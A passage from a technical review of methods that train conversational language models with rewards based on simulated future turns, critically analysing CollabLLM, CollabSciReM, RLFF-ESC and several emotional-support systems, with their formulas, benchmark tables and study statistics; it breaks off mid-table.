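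Neither account includes a significance test. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the plain model. At those sizes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 35 points for the 17.6-point difference in document ratings and about 4 to 39 for the difference in engagement. The evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging is therefore a bit stronger than the evidence that they liked their documents more.

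CollabLLM users also took 10.4% less time than users of the plain model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. The 10.4% saving was 129 seconds, which implies about 18.5 minutes instead of 20.7. Since everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, the saving probably comes mostly from faster exchanges. The minimum also meant that users had to continue even if an assistant produced a good draft straight away.

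The instructions to participants helped assistants that ask questions. Wu and colleagues told participants to share their planning notes gradually rather than all at once, and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. This made the participants resemble the simulated user from training. Outside the study, people may paste in everything they have or ignore a question they find annoying. The comparison with the prompted model is fairer in this respect because both assistants ask questions.

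One participant complained that the plain model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another found that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. CollabLLM had a milder version of this fault. One user said it had asked them to repeat information and wasn't up to date enough to help with a recent sporting event.

One participant liked that CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they had never thought of. In training, the simulated user already had a finished article as its goal, so a question could only bring out preferences the user started with. If CollabLLM does help people develop their ideas, this is a side effect of the training, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

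The study covers only one kind of task, and nobody has published a similar test of CollabLLM with real programmers or students. The assistants were all versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, so the study can't show whether the training would improve a stronger model, or whether writers would prefer CollabLLM to a stronger model without this training. Such gains may also not be typical. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study with 283 people, that an assistant trained with a role-played simulator won only 51% of comparisons against its untrained version.

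### Adapting the reward to scientific conversations

Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026), in *CollabSciReM*, adapted the scheme for conversations in which a researcher plans a study. They took research questions and methods from 700 papers and had GPT-4o-mini write about 8,600 conversations based on them. GPT-5-mini then scored each reply, taking into account up to four later turns. They used these scores to train two Llama and two Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that is less likely to overfit when one reply is always preferred.

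Their reward has more parts than CollabLLM's. It weights accuracy at 1.3, completeness at 0.9, justification at 0.8, logical flow at 0.6, clarity at 0.4, interactivity and novelty at 0.3 each, and formatting at 0.2. It also includes a length penalty with a weight of 0.4. Interactivity therefore accounts for only about 6% of the points a reply can earn.

For comparison, Gaddipati and colleagues trained the same models on the same conversations with a general reward modelled on CollabLLM's. It combines accuracy (weight 1.0), interactivity (0.5) and a length penalty (0.5), whereas the original gives interactivity the same weight as task success.

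Each model then held four-turn conversations with a simulated researcher about 300 other papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from a different model family, compared the conversations in pairs, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second. For all four models, the version trained with the scientific reward won more often than the version trained with the general one. The comparison is cleanest for Llama-3.1-8B because both versions wrote 474 tokens per turn, and there the scientific version won 65.3% of the time.

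In one example, a simulated researcher wants to test a method for removing noise from medical scans and asks the general version for key studies. That version names an article in the journal *Radiology* and gives precise scanner settings, but in the reference it gives a turn later, it writes "Insert DOI here" instead of the article's identifier. The scientific version, in its own conversation, suggests using pilot data to estimate variability and adds a power analysis, which calculates how large a study needs to be.

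The scientific version was meant to improve scientific conversations, but it did worse than the untrained version for three of the four models, winning only 33.5 to 45.5% of the judge's comparisons. For the fourth model, the judge found the two about equal. Length may explain some of this, because the untrained models wrote replies 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, and language-model judges tend to favor longer replies.

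Benchmarks with fixed answers give a mixed picture too. These are the results for the larger model from each family:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: untrained | general reward | scientific reward | Qwen-2.5-7B: untrained | general reward | scientific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-D, graduate science questions (%) | 22.6 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| MMLU, exam questions (%) | 49.0 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 64.3 |
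| TheoremQA, applying theorems (%) | 19.3 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| MINT, problems solved within five turns (%) | 47.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |

Llama's 9-point gain on GPQA-D is the most striking improvement, but the untrained model scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating an answer more reliably. Gaddipati and colleagues suggest this explanation for a smaller Llama model that scored near chance on MMLU.

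Answer length explains much of the rest. On GPQA-D, the scientific reward cut Llama's average answer from 1,644 tokens to 611. Removing the length penalty and the formatting reward raised the average to 1,966 tokens, and accuracy fell back to 23.1%. On MINT, the same change raised success from 36.9% to 48.3%. Shorter answers seem to help on multiple-choice questions but hurt on problems that need long calculations.

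The general reward was also sensitive to its weights. With CollabSciReM's weights for the same three terms, GPQA-D accuracy dropped from 30.0% to 22.7%, and answers grew from 479 tokens to 1,295. Gaddipati and colleagues take this as evidence that the scientific terms matter more than the weights. But it also means that a fairly small change in the weights can remove the entire gain from a reward like CollabLLM's. A good or bad result for one set of weights may therefore not hold for another.

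In the human evaluation, 25 experts with graduate degrees in fields such as medicine, law and computer science each talked to three anonymous assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B: the untrained model, one trained only for accuracy and interactivity, and CollabSciReM. The second had no length penalty, unlike the general version in the benchmarks.

CollabSciReM scored 0.56 points higher than this second assistant on novelty, on a five-point scale (p = 0.023). Its lead on logical justification wasn't significant (p = 0.085), and the two scored the same on interaction quality. Since participants rated three qualities, a strict correction for multiple tests would also make the novelty result non-significant. The experts judged 52% of CollabSciReM's responses free of made-up content, compared with 44% for the second assistant and 40% for the untrained model. If each expert gave one verdict per assistant,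 these percentages correspond to 13, 11 and 10 experts. Some experts found CollabSciReM's answers too concise, which is consistent with the judge's preference for the untrained models' longer replies.

### Stronger models and other ways to reward a question

No one seems to have published a replication of CollabLLM on a much stronger model. Wu and colleagues released three models, one for each kind of task, all based on Llama-3.1-8B, and CollabSciReM stays in the same size range. The training could help the strongest assistants less, because they already write better code and solve harder problems, or more, because they can make better use of the answers to their questions.

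Models can also be trained to ask clarifying questions without look-ahead. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for the quality of its clarifying questions but not for completing the task. On tasks such as booking a restaurant, the trained model's success rate was still 80% higher than the base model's and about 5% higher than that of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.0. So a small model can compete with a strong one when success depends on asking for missing details.

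Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem to CollabLLM in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, with tests on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. They train a model to infer from the final result how much each turn contributed, and report that this improves on existing methods whether combined with PPO, GRPO or a third algorithm. Because they assign credit to turns differently from CollabLLM, their success doesn't confirm that CollabLLM's short simulated futures work on stronger models.

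*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) keeps the look-ahead and deals with the problem that CollabLLM's judge can reward a question for being asked. Its immediate reward for a question is

$$R_{\mathrm{imm}}=\alpha\min(|\Delta|,\delta_{\max})$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the number of new pieces of information that the question brings out, $\alpha$ scales the reward, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap that stops a single very productive question from dominating the training. A question that brings out nothing new, such as one the user has already answered, earns zero. The method adds a look-ahead value, but it samples the continuations from a graph of conversations built in advance, which avoids running new simulations for every question.

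### Measured behaviours and examples

The claim that CollabLLM is a better collaborator covers several behaviours, and only some of them have numbers behind them.

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asks more when a question is ambiguous | Measured on Abg-CoQA |
| Asks more when a question is clear | Measured on Abg-CoQA |
| Writes less per conversation | Measured with simulated users |
| Comes across as interactive | Rated by a language-model judge and by writers |
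| Asks the questions that matter most | Examples, such as the one about tokenizers |
| Avoids adding steps nobody asked for | The same coding example |
| Suggests useful ideas, such as adding anecdotes to an article | An example and a participant's comment |
| Helps a writer focus on one part of a story at a time | A participant's comment |
| Remembers what the user has already said | No count, and one complaint that it didn't |

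Researchers could measure several of these from saved conversations. They could count how many of the assistant's questions ask for information the user has already given, and how many of the user's answers change the next draft.

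## Simulated support conversations scored by whether the user feels better

Yang and colleagues reward a supportive reply based on whether a simulated person seems to feel better a few turns later and how few turns that takes. They use this reward because comforting someone, for example after a breakup, doesn't produce a program to test or an article to compare with a reference. Their method is called RLFF-ESC, for "reinforcement learning from future-oriented feedback for emotional support conversations".

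Some earlier systems looked ahead only to choose a type of reply from a fixed list. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to pick one of eight support strategies, such as asking a question, and ChatGPT then wrote a reply that followed it. ChatGPT also played the person in distress and judged whether their problem was solved. Yang and colleagues keep the simulated person and the judge but train the model that writes the replies, so it isn't limited to a list of strategies.

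### How a reply gets its score

The simulations start from partly finished conversations in two datasets. ESConv contains 1,300 conversations in which crowd workers sought and gave emotional support. ExTES contains 11,177 conversations that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. At each starting point, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, writes four candidate replies.

Each candidate gets one simulated future. The simulated person answers, the assistant replies again and the person answers again. The judge then scores the conversation for the first time, and scores it again after each further exchange. The simulation stops when a score is above a threshold or when it reaches the limit of eight turns.

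The instructions for the simulated person are much shorter than CollabLLM's. They name an emotion and a type of problem, such as sadness about sleep problems, describe the situation, and limit each message to "only one short and succinct sentence". They give the person no personality or reason to hold back, so how easily the person cheers up depends on the underlying model's default behavior.

The much larger Qwen2.5-72B simulates the person and acts as the judge in training, and GPT-4o does both in the tests. Using Qwen in training saves money, and switching models for the tests guards against the quirks of a single simulator, as in the earlier work on clarifying questions.

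The judge's prompt asks whether the patient's issue has been solved. The judge has to answer with one of seven labels, which the researchers convert to numbers:

| Judge's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Significantly worse | −1 |
| Moderately worse | −0.5 |
| Slightly worse | −0.25 |
| Same | 0 |
| Slightly better | 0.25 |
| Moderately better | 0.5 |
| Significantly better | 1 |

The question doesn't quite match the labels, because it is about a problem and they describe feelings. Someone whose sister is in hospital may feel better after talking about it even though the problem hasn't changed. The steps are also uneven. Going from "moderately better" to "significantly better" adds as much as going from "same" to "moderately better".

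In the tests, the judge answers ten times and the researchers average the results, so a score can fall between the values in the table. For example, six answers of "significantly better" and four of "moderately better" give 0.8.

The reward for the candidate reply combines the final score $s$ with the number of turns $n$:

$$r=\frac{1}{2}\left(s+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ counts the simulated person's answers, starting with the answer to the candidate. It is always at least 2, because the judge waits for the second answer, so the highest possible reward is 0.75. These are three possible outcomes:

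| Final score $s$ | Turns $n$ | $1/n$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.567 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.600 |

The person who ends at 0.8 feels better than the one who ends at 0.7, but the reply that led to 0.8 gets a lower reward because the conversation took an extra turn. Even near-complete relief after four turns gets no more reward than a final score of 0.7 after two.

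The penalty for an extra turn shrinks as the conversation goes on. Going from two turns to three cancels out a gain of 0.167 in the final score, going from three to four cancels out 0.083, and going from seven to eight only 0.018. The pressure to be quick is therefore greatest at the start, when a supporter would normally be finding out what is wrong. A question can still be rewarded more than quick advice if it leads to a much better final score, or if the advice never gets the person past the threshold. Deng and colleagues also penalise slow conversations, but their method deducts the same 0.1 for every turn that doesn't settle the problem.

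Yang and colleagues say they want to reward enduring emotional improvement. However, their simulation ends as soon as the score passes the threshold, so the reward is the same whether the improvement lasts or disappears in the next message.

### From a score to a yes or no

Yang and colleagues train a reward model on the simulations they already have, so that they don't need to simulate a conversation for every reply that GRPO samples. They label a reply 1 if its reward is above a cut-off $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. They then train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict this label from the conversation so far and the reply. In the main text, they describe the Llama model as frozen, with only a final layer trained, but in the appendix they say they fine-tuned the whole model.

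The reward in GRPO is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{fut}}+0.5\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{fut}}$ is the classifier's prediction. $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the model writes out its reasoning and its reply in separate, correctly marked parts, and 0 otherwise. The person in distress sees only the reply.

This process discards information at every step. The judge reads the conversation from the beginning and reduces it to one number, so the score includes any progress made before the candidate reply. In *MICA*, Zhang and colleagues point out that scoring a person's state instead of the latest change in it can make a poor reply look good because the person was already doing well. Comparing four replies to the same history reduces this problem, but the yes-or-no labels aren't based on that comparison.

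Adding the speed term makes the reward combine how much relief the user feels with how quickly it comes. A reward of 0.6 can mean moderate relief after two turns or strong relief after four, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two.

The cut-off turns each reward into a label of 0 or 1, which removes most of the remaining detail. Yang and colleagues don't give its value. If it were 0.5, a conversation that ended after two turns would need a final score above 0.5 to earn a 1, rising to above 0.67 after three turns and above 0.8 after five. In one of the paper's showcase conversations, a simulated person with sleep problems reaches a score of 0.8 after five exchanges. The opening reply's reward would be exactly 0.5, which is not above the cut-off, so its label would be 0.

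Both 0.567 and 0.600 would earn a 1 at this cut-off, so the labels would no longer favor the faster conversation in the table above. They favor it only if $\delta$ is at least 0.567 and below 0.600. The labels can therefore erase the effect of the speed bonus or turn it into the difference between success and failure, depending on where $\delta$ falls relative to the scores.

The classifier makes its prediction without seeing a simulated future, so it can only learn what usually follows a certain kind of reply. This helps because, with one simulated future per candidate, a good reply sometimes gets a 0 when the simulated person happens to react badly. A classifier trained on many examples can average out some of that bad luck. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the classifier predicts the simulated outcome correctly.

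GRPO then removes the scale of the differences between the replies' scores. If the classifier gives four correctly formatted replies 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Tiny differences that may only reflect the classifier's errors can therefore change the policy as much as large ones.

The assistant in the simulations also differs from the model that the reward is meant to improve, as in CollabLLM's first round of data. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote the assistant's side in the only set of reward-model data that the paper describes, but Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model as well as Qwen.

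### Success with simulated help-seekers

Yang and colleagues count a test conversation as a success if GPT-4o's combined score goes above 0.5 within eight turns. The table shows success rates in percent for their method and some of the alternatives, each with two base models.

| Method | ESConv, Llama-3.1-8B | ESConv, Qwen2.5-7B | ExTES, Llama-3.1-8B | ExTES, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 6.2 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
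| Fine-tuning on support conversations | 6.1 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Strategy planner from Deng and colleagues | 20.8 | 26.9 | – | – |
| ICL-AIF | 23.4 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 30.3 |
| RLFF-ESC | 35.5 | 41.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |

ICL-AIF, the best alternative, also uses simulated conversations. Two models play the supporter and the person seeking support, and a third gives feedback that helps them plan. ICL-AIF doesn't change any model's weights.

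On ESConv, RLFF-ESC with Qwen leads it by 13 percentage points. Their success rates match 54 and 37 successes in the 130 conversations of the dataset's usual test set. If the two results came from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 25 points. The improvement is probably real in this simulation, but its size is uncertain.

On ExTES, the lead is only about 2 points with either base model. Even testing on a full tenth of the dataset, about 1,100 conversations, would leave a margin of error of about 4 points, so these results are too close to show that RLFF-ESC is better there. The method also gained little when Zhang and colleagues reran it for *EmoLLM* with the newer Qwen3-8B, raising success on another dataset from 88.7% to 90.8%.

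The trained 7-billion-parameter model also beat three much larger models on ESConv. GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of conversations, Qwen2.5-72B in 27.7% and Llama-3.1-405B in 23.9%. These models are all from 2024 and were not trained for this task. The lead over GPT-4o is 14 conversations, which is slightly too few to rule out chance if the samples are independent.

RLFF-ESC averaged 7.18 turns against 7.43 for ICL-AIF with Qwen, but this difference adds little to the evidence. Averages so close to eight suggest that every failed conversation counts as eight turns. In that case, successful conversations took about six turns with either method, and RLFF-ESC has the lower average only because it succeeded more often. The speed bonus doesn't seem to have made its successful conversations shorter than ICL-AIF's.

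### What the ablations tell apart

A better baseline than the standard prompt is the untrained Qwen model with RLFF-ESC's own prompt, which tells it to reason before replying. This raises success on ESConv from 16.9% to 26.5% without any training. Yang and colleagues then compared several ways of using the simulations:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Success on ESConv (%) |
|---|---|
| RLFF-ESC's prompt, no training | 26.5 |
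| DPO | 31.5 |
| GRPO with an untrained reward model | 18.5 |
| GRPO with a ranking reward model | 26.9 |
| GRPO with the yes-or-no classifier | 41.5 |

The untrained reward model gives arbitrary scores, and training on them made the assistant worse. So the gain from the classifier doesn't come simply from running GRPO.

The ranking model's failure to help much is more surprising, because it learned to order replies by their simulated rewards, which preserves information that the classifier loses. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification gives the policy simpler guidance. Noise may also be a reason. With only one simulated future per reply, the order of two similar replies is largely luck, but a ranking model still has to learn it. A yes-or-no label ignores the difference unless the two rewards fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Simulating several futures per reply would test this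 explanation.

For DPO, the researchers chose the reply with the highest reward from each group of four and rejected the one with the lowest. The 5-point gain suggests that the simulated scores are useful even without a reward model. The GRPO version also had the classifier and learned from new replies as its behaviour changed, so these results don't show that GRPO is the better algorithm for these scores.

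The ablation leaves out the most important comparison for a look-ahead reward, a version whose classifier learned from scores of the reply alone, with no simulated future. The 15-point gain from training could therefore come from looking ahead or from any sensible reward for supportive replies. The ablation also doesn't test removing the speed term.

### How much the success rate depends on the judge

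Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. When Deng and colleagues tested on ESConv, plain ChatGPT succeeded 76.9% of the time and their strategy planner 84.6%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the same planner reached only 20.8% or 26.9%. The later tests used smaller models to write the replies, replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4o as the simulated person and judge, and had seven answer levels instead of four, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

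The threshold also matters a lot. When Yang and colleagues counted a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, success rates rose considerably for RLFF-ESC and the alternatives, though the methods ranked in roughly the same order. Many conversations therefore end at exactly 0.5, the score if all ten answers are "moderately better". Changing one answer to "significantly better" would raise the score to 0.55 and turn the failure into a success. The paper includes a successful conversation that scored 0.55.

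Repeated answers make the judge more reliable. Deng and colleagues compared their ChatGPT judge with human labels of the simulated person's state and found that F1 on ESConv rose from 88.2 with one answer to 93.4 with ten.

Yang and colleagues checked their judge on 100 ESConv conversations. The judge and three people with a background in psychology each decided whether the emotional issue of the person seeking support had been resolved. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.798 among the three people and 0.786 between the judge and their majority verdict.

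The judge therefore rates these conversations much as the annotators do. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because the majority opinion of three people is more consistent than one person's. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge in this check was GPT-4o, which scored the tests, or Qwen2.5-72B, which scored the training data.

The judge and the three annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong about how the person feels. They may all mistake a polite "thank you, that helps" for real improvement. The help-seekers in ESConv rated their own negative emotion before and after each conversation, so comparing the judge's scores with those ratings would have been a better check.

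### What the trained model does differently

In a separate evaluation, three annotators with psychology backgrounds compared RLFF-ESC's replies with those of each alternative, using 100 ESConv conversations. They preferred RLFF-ESC to ICL-AIF in 74% of comparisons overall, with 66% for fluency, 78% for empathy, and 76% each for suggestions and identifying the problem. The annotators preferred it by larger margins over every other method, including 92% to 8% over the standard prompt.

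Every percentage in these results is even, which would be unlikely with 100 comparisons per method and suggests there were 50. Even with 50, a win rate of 74% would be clearly above half. But the annotators didn't compare RLFF-ESC with the untrained model using the same prompt, so their ratings can't separate the effect of training from that of reasoning before each reply. The standard prompt may also have been a weak baseline, because the original version from Deng and colleagues told the assistant to write only one short sentence.

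Readers liked the replies, but their ratings don't show what training changed. Yang and colleagues don't measure how often the model asks questions, how early it gives advice or how long its replies are, either before or after training. The only evidence on these habits is a few published examples, and they conflict.

In the conversation about sleep problems, the trained model first asks what has been going on in the person's life. The simulated person mentions work stress, then tight deadlines and a fear of disappointing people. The model doesn't suggest setting aside time each day to reflect until its third reply. The person calls this a good idea and soon feels hopeful, without having tried it or slept any better.

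Another simulated person is frightened because their sister is in hospital after a serious accident. The model acknowledges the fear in one sentence, then immediately recommends staying informed and talking regularly to the medical team. It asks no questions until its next reply. The conversation still counts as a success, with a score of 0.55, although one might expect a look-ahead reward to discourage such quick problem-solving.

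In a third example, a 24-year-old with a drinking problem wants treatment but worries about how counsellors and others will judge them. RLFF-ESC's reply praises their courage and strength at length but never mentions the fear of being judged. ICL-AIF's reply mentions that fear and adds that many people with an addiction feel the same way. Yang and colleagues still present RLFF-ESC's reply as better at identifying the person's concerns.

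Annotators' ratings of the earlier strategy planner were less one-sided, which makes them more informative about behaviour. Annotators preferred the planner's suggestions to those of Ask-an-Expert, a method that prompts a model for expert advice on how to reply, by 52% to 12%. But they found Ask-an-Expert more comforting, by 27% to 14%. Deng and colleagues think this is because Ask-an-Expert mostly chooses empathetic strategies, while their planner also explores and tries to solve the problem. Rewarding a planner for solving the problem may therefore improve its advice without making it more comforting.

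All these ratings come from people reading someone else's conversation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess changes in users' emotional intensity, and they plan studies with users.

### Rewriting weak replies in hindsight

A slightly older method, from *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, had already gone through a small test of this kind. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) also start from ESConv, but they look for better replies in conversations that have already ended, reasoning that a supporter's mistake is easier to spot once the other person has reacted.

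In one example, a student is under too much pressure from their parents to do well. The supporter urges the student not to wait too long before seeking help, because such problems tend to get worse. Given the whole conversation, GPT-3.5 identifies three places where the supporter could have done better. It flags this reply because the urgency could add to the student's stress, and writes a gentler one that asks when the student might feel comfortable contacting a counsellor.

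The method picks one of the three improved replies at random and discards everything that came after the original reply. A GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on 100 of the human conversations then writes both sides of the rest of the conversation. In this example, the student says they will probably contact a counsellor by next week, asks about free counselling and admits they are afraid of failing.

GPT-3.5 also scores the result. Its prompt contains ten conversations, each with the help-seeker's own ratings of their negative emotion before and after, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 then estimates the final rating for the new conversation, and the reward is the drop from the starting rating. The student started at 4 and GPT-3.5 estimates a 2 at the end, so the reward is 2. Unlike the RLFF-ESC judge, this one is given real people's ratings of their own feelings, but it still has to estimate what a simulated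 person would have felt.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the model that writes the continuations because ordinary language models produced "overly agreeable" help-seekers who wrote too formally. They also trained a version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards and sometimes used it to simulate people who are harder to help.

This precaution is especially important here because the original conversation has a real ending rated by a real person, while the rewritten one has a simulated ending with an estimated rating. If simulated people cheer up too easily, almost any rewrite will look like an improvement. RLFF-ESC avoids this bias because all four of its candidates have simulated endings.

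The rewritten conversations expand the dataset to five times its original size. Hong and colleagues then train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of conversations and needs no simulator during training. The method estimates how good the final outcome will be after each possible next token and adjusts the model's choices accordingly:

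$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)\propto\hat{\pi}_{\beta}(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha(\hat{Q}(s,a)-\hat{V}(s))}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the next token. $\hat{\pi}_{\beta}$ is a model that imitates the dataset, $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated outcome after choosing $a$, and $\hat{V}$ is the estimated outcome before a token is chosen. A token becomes more likely if its estimated outcome is better than usual, and $\alpha$ sets how much more likely. Because the estimates draw on many conversations, the model can combine a good opening from one with a good recovery from another.

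### Fifteen people and their own ratings

For the counselling test, 15 people each had three conversations with every assistant, in random order and without knowing which was which. A conversation could last up to 15 turns. The participants then rated the assistants from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded how far each person's negative emotion had fallen. These are the averages:

| Assistant | Natural | Comforting | Helpful | Fall in negative emotion |
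|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a reasoning prompt | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on fully invented conversations | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best conversations, including rewritten ones | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on human and rewritten conversations | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

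The full method scored highest on helpfulness, and its lead of 0.8 points is large enough to be convincing even with so few participants. Its lead on the emotional measure is only 0.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9, so that difference could be due to chance. The full method was no more comforting than the assistant trained on invented conversations.

Hong and colleagues attribute the gain in helpfulness to the fact that only their assistant recommended things to do. In the published examples, the reply from the assistant trained on invented conversations ends with the hope that the person will get through it. The assistant trained with the full method suggests breathing exercises, meditation or soothing music. Its reply also claims that talking to friends and family helps it personally, which presumably comes from the human supporters in its training data.

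Unlike the RLFF-ESC tests, the study measured participants' own reports, but the distress they reported may not have been real. Each participant picked one problem from the dataset, such as depression or a job crisis, and discussed it in every conversation. Some may have chosen a problem they had, but others may have been acting, in which case a fall in negative emotion shows how well they thought the assistant would have helped.

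Hong and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant that asks for donations to the charity Save the Children, and they tested it on both real and simulated people. Real participants, who could give up to $2 and keep the rest, donated $0.57 on average, compared with $0.52 for the next-best assistant. Simulated people donated $0.85, compared with $0.64, so the assistant's lead was about four times as large in the simulation. The researchers had made half of the simulated people unfriendly or sceptical, and they think fewer of the real participants were hard to persuade.

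## Predicting the user's next state without writing out the conversation

In RLFF-ESC, a model writes every message from the person in distress, but the reward is calculated from only the number of turns and a score for how the person feels. Several other methods predict the user's reaction more directly, with one simulated message or none.

### Two early forms

The system in Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, is called MultiESC. Before each reply it chooses one of the eight support strategies in ESConv, such as asking a question or sharing a similar experience, and then writes a reply that follows it. A strategy $s$ after the history $h$ gets the score

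$$F(s)=\log P(s\mid h)+\lambda\sum_{c\in C}P(c\mid s,h)\,\hat f(s,c,h)$$

Here $c$ is a continuation, meaning the strategy that might come next, and $C$ contains the six likeliest continuations. $\hat f$ is the predicted feedback from the user, and $\lambda$, which is 0.7, sets how much the prediction counts. The look-ahead covers two turns, including the current one. The log term is high for strategies that human supporters often use at that point. (The paper prints it with a minus sign, which would favour unlikely strategies, so this is presumably a slip.)

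Suppose self-disclosure has a probability of 0.3 and an expected feedback of 3.0, while a question has a probability of 0.2 and an expected feedback of 3.8. Self-disclosure scores −1.20 + 2.10 = 0.90, and the question scores −1.61 + 2.66 = 1.05. MultiESC therefore asks the question, although self-disclosure is more probable.

Cheng and colleagues took the idea from A\* search, a method for finding the shortest route. For each place it could explore next, A\* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, A\* is certain to find a shortest route. MultiESC uses a similar sum but has no such guarantee. Its log term measures how usual a strategy is rather than the distance already covered, and it commits to one strategy per turn without going back to try another.

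The feedback predictor learned from ratings by real help-seekers in ESConv, who scored every two turns, on a five-point scale, how much their distress had eased. But its only inputs are the names of the strategies and a summary of the user's earlier states, so it makes the same prediction for a tactful question and a clumsy one. The human supporters in the training data also chose their strategies for their own reasons. If they mostly made suggestions late in a conversation, when people already felt better, the predictor may overestimate how much suggestions help.

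MultiESC uses the prediction only to plan each reply and doesn't train on it, so this isn't strictly a look-ahead reward. Cheng and colleagues compared the system with a version that had no look-ahead, a test that RLFF-ESC lacks. Four graduate students played help-seekers from 128 ESConv conversations and chatted with both versions. They preferred the full system overall by 46.1% to 32.0%. It did better at identifying the problem (46.9% to 28.9%) and making suggestions (44.5% to 30.5%), but slightly worse on empathy (35.9% to 39.1%). Only the difference in identifying the problem was significant at the 5% level.

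Look-ahead also increased how often the system chose the human supporter's strategy, from 38.8% to 42.0% of cases. Predicted feedback rose from 3.36 to 3.85, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the system selects strategies for high predicted feedback.

SUPPORTER, from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, does train on a reward that involves the future. It takes that future from the recorded conversation. The model writes a reply at some point in an ESConv conversation, and the reward compares the reply with the message that the real user sent next:

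$$r=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{t_{\max}}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|p(y)-p(u)\big|\right)$$

An emotion classifier scores how positive the model's reply sounds, $p(y)$, and how positive the user's next message sounds, $p(u)$. $t$ is the turn number and $t_{\max}$ is 10. Another reward uses a second classifier to check whether the reply and the user's next message fit together.

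The user was answering a human supporter and never saw the model's reply, so their next message stays the same whatever the model writes. The formula therefore rewards a reply for matching the user's mood, not for improving it. If the recorded message is despairing, a reply that sounds equally despairing gets the most credit.

The turn factor also works against its stated purpose. Zhou and colleagues want a closer match towards the end of the conversation, but the factor shrinks from 0.95 at turn 2 to 0.16 at turn 9, so later matches count for less.

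Three crowd workers found SUPPORTER more supportive than BlenderBot-Joint, an earlier system that picks a strategy before replying, by 59.2% to 34.1%. No comparison removes only the rewards based on the next message. The model's score on its own next-turn emotion measure rose from 0.402 to 0.409 after reinforcement learning, so this reward probably didn't change much.

### One simulated reaction to each reply

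Simulating the user's next message solves SUPPORTER's problem, because the simulated user can then react to the reply the model wrote. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for LUSTER, an assistant that helps people find trains, hotels and restaurants.

At each turn, LUSTER writes six candidate replies to the same history. A user simulator reacts to each one with a message and an emotion label, such as "satisfied", "neutral" or "dissatisfied". The reward is +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one, regardless of the message's wording. Feng and colleagues then score each reply relative to the group, as in GRPO, though they train with PPO. They call this relative score the *emotion advantage*.

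If two replies lead to a positive emotion, three to a neutral one and one to a negative one, the rewards are about 1.21, −0.24 and −1.70. A reply with a neutral reaction gets a negative reward because other replies did better. If all six reactions are the same, the researchers discard the group. One randomly chosen reply then continues the conversation.

The simulator's emotion predictions are rough. Their macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights every emotion equally, is 52.1%.

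The next emotion can't reveal whether the user will end up with the right train, so Feng and colleagues add a long-term reward for completing the task. They tested each reward separately in 3,000 simulated conversations, with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model:

| Training | Task success (%) | User sentiment (−1 to 1) | Wrong or missing details (%) |
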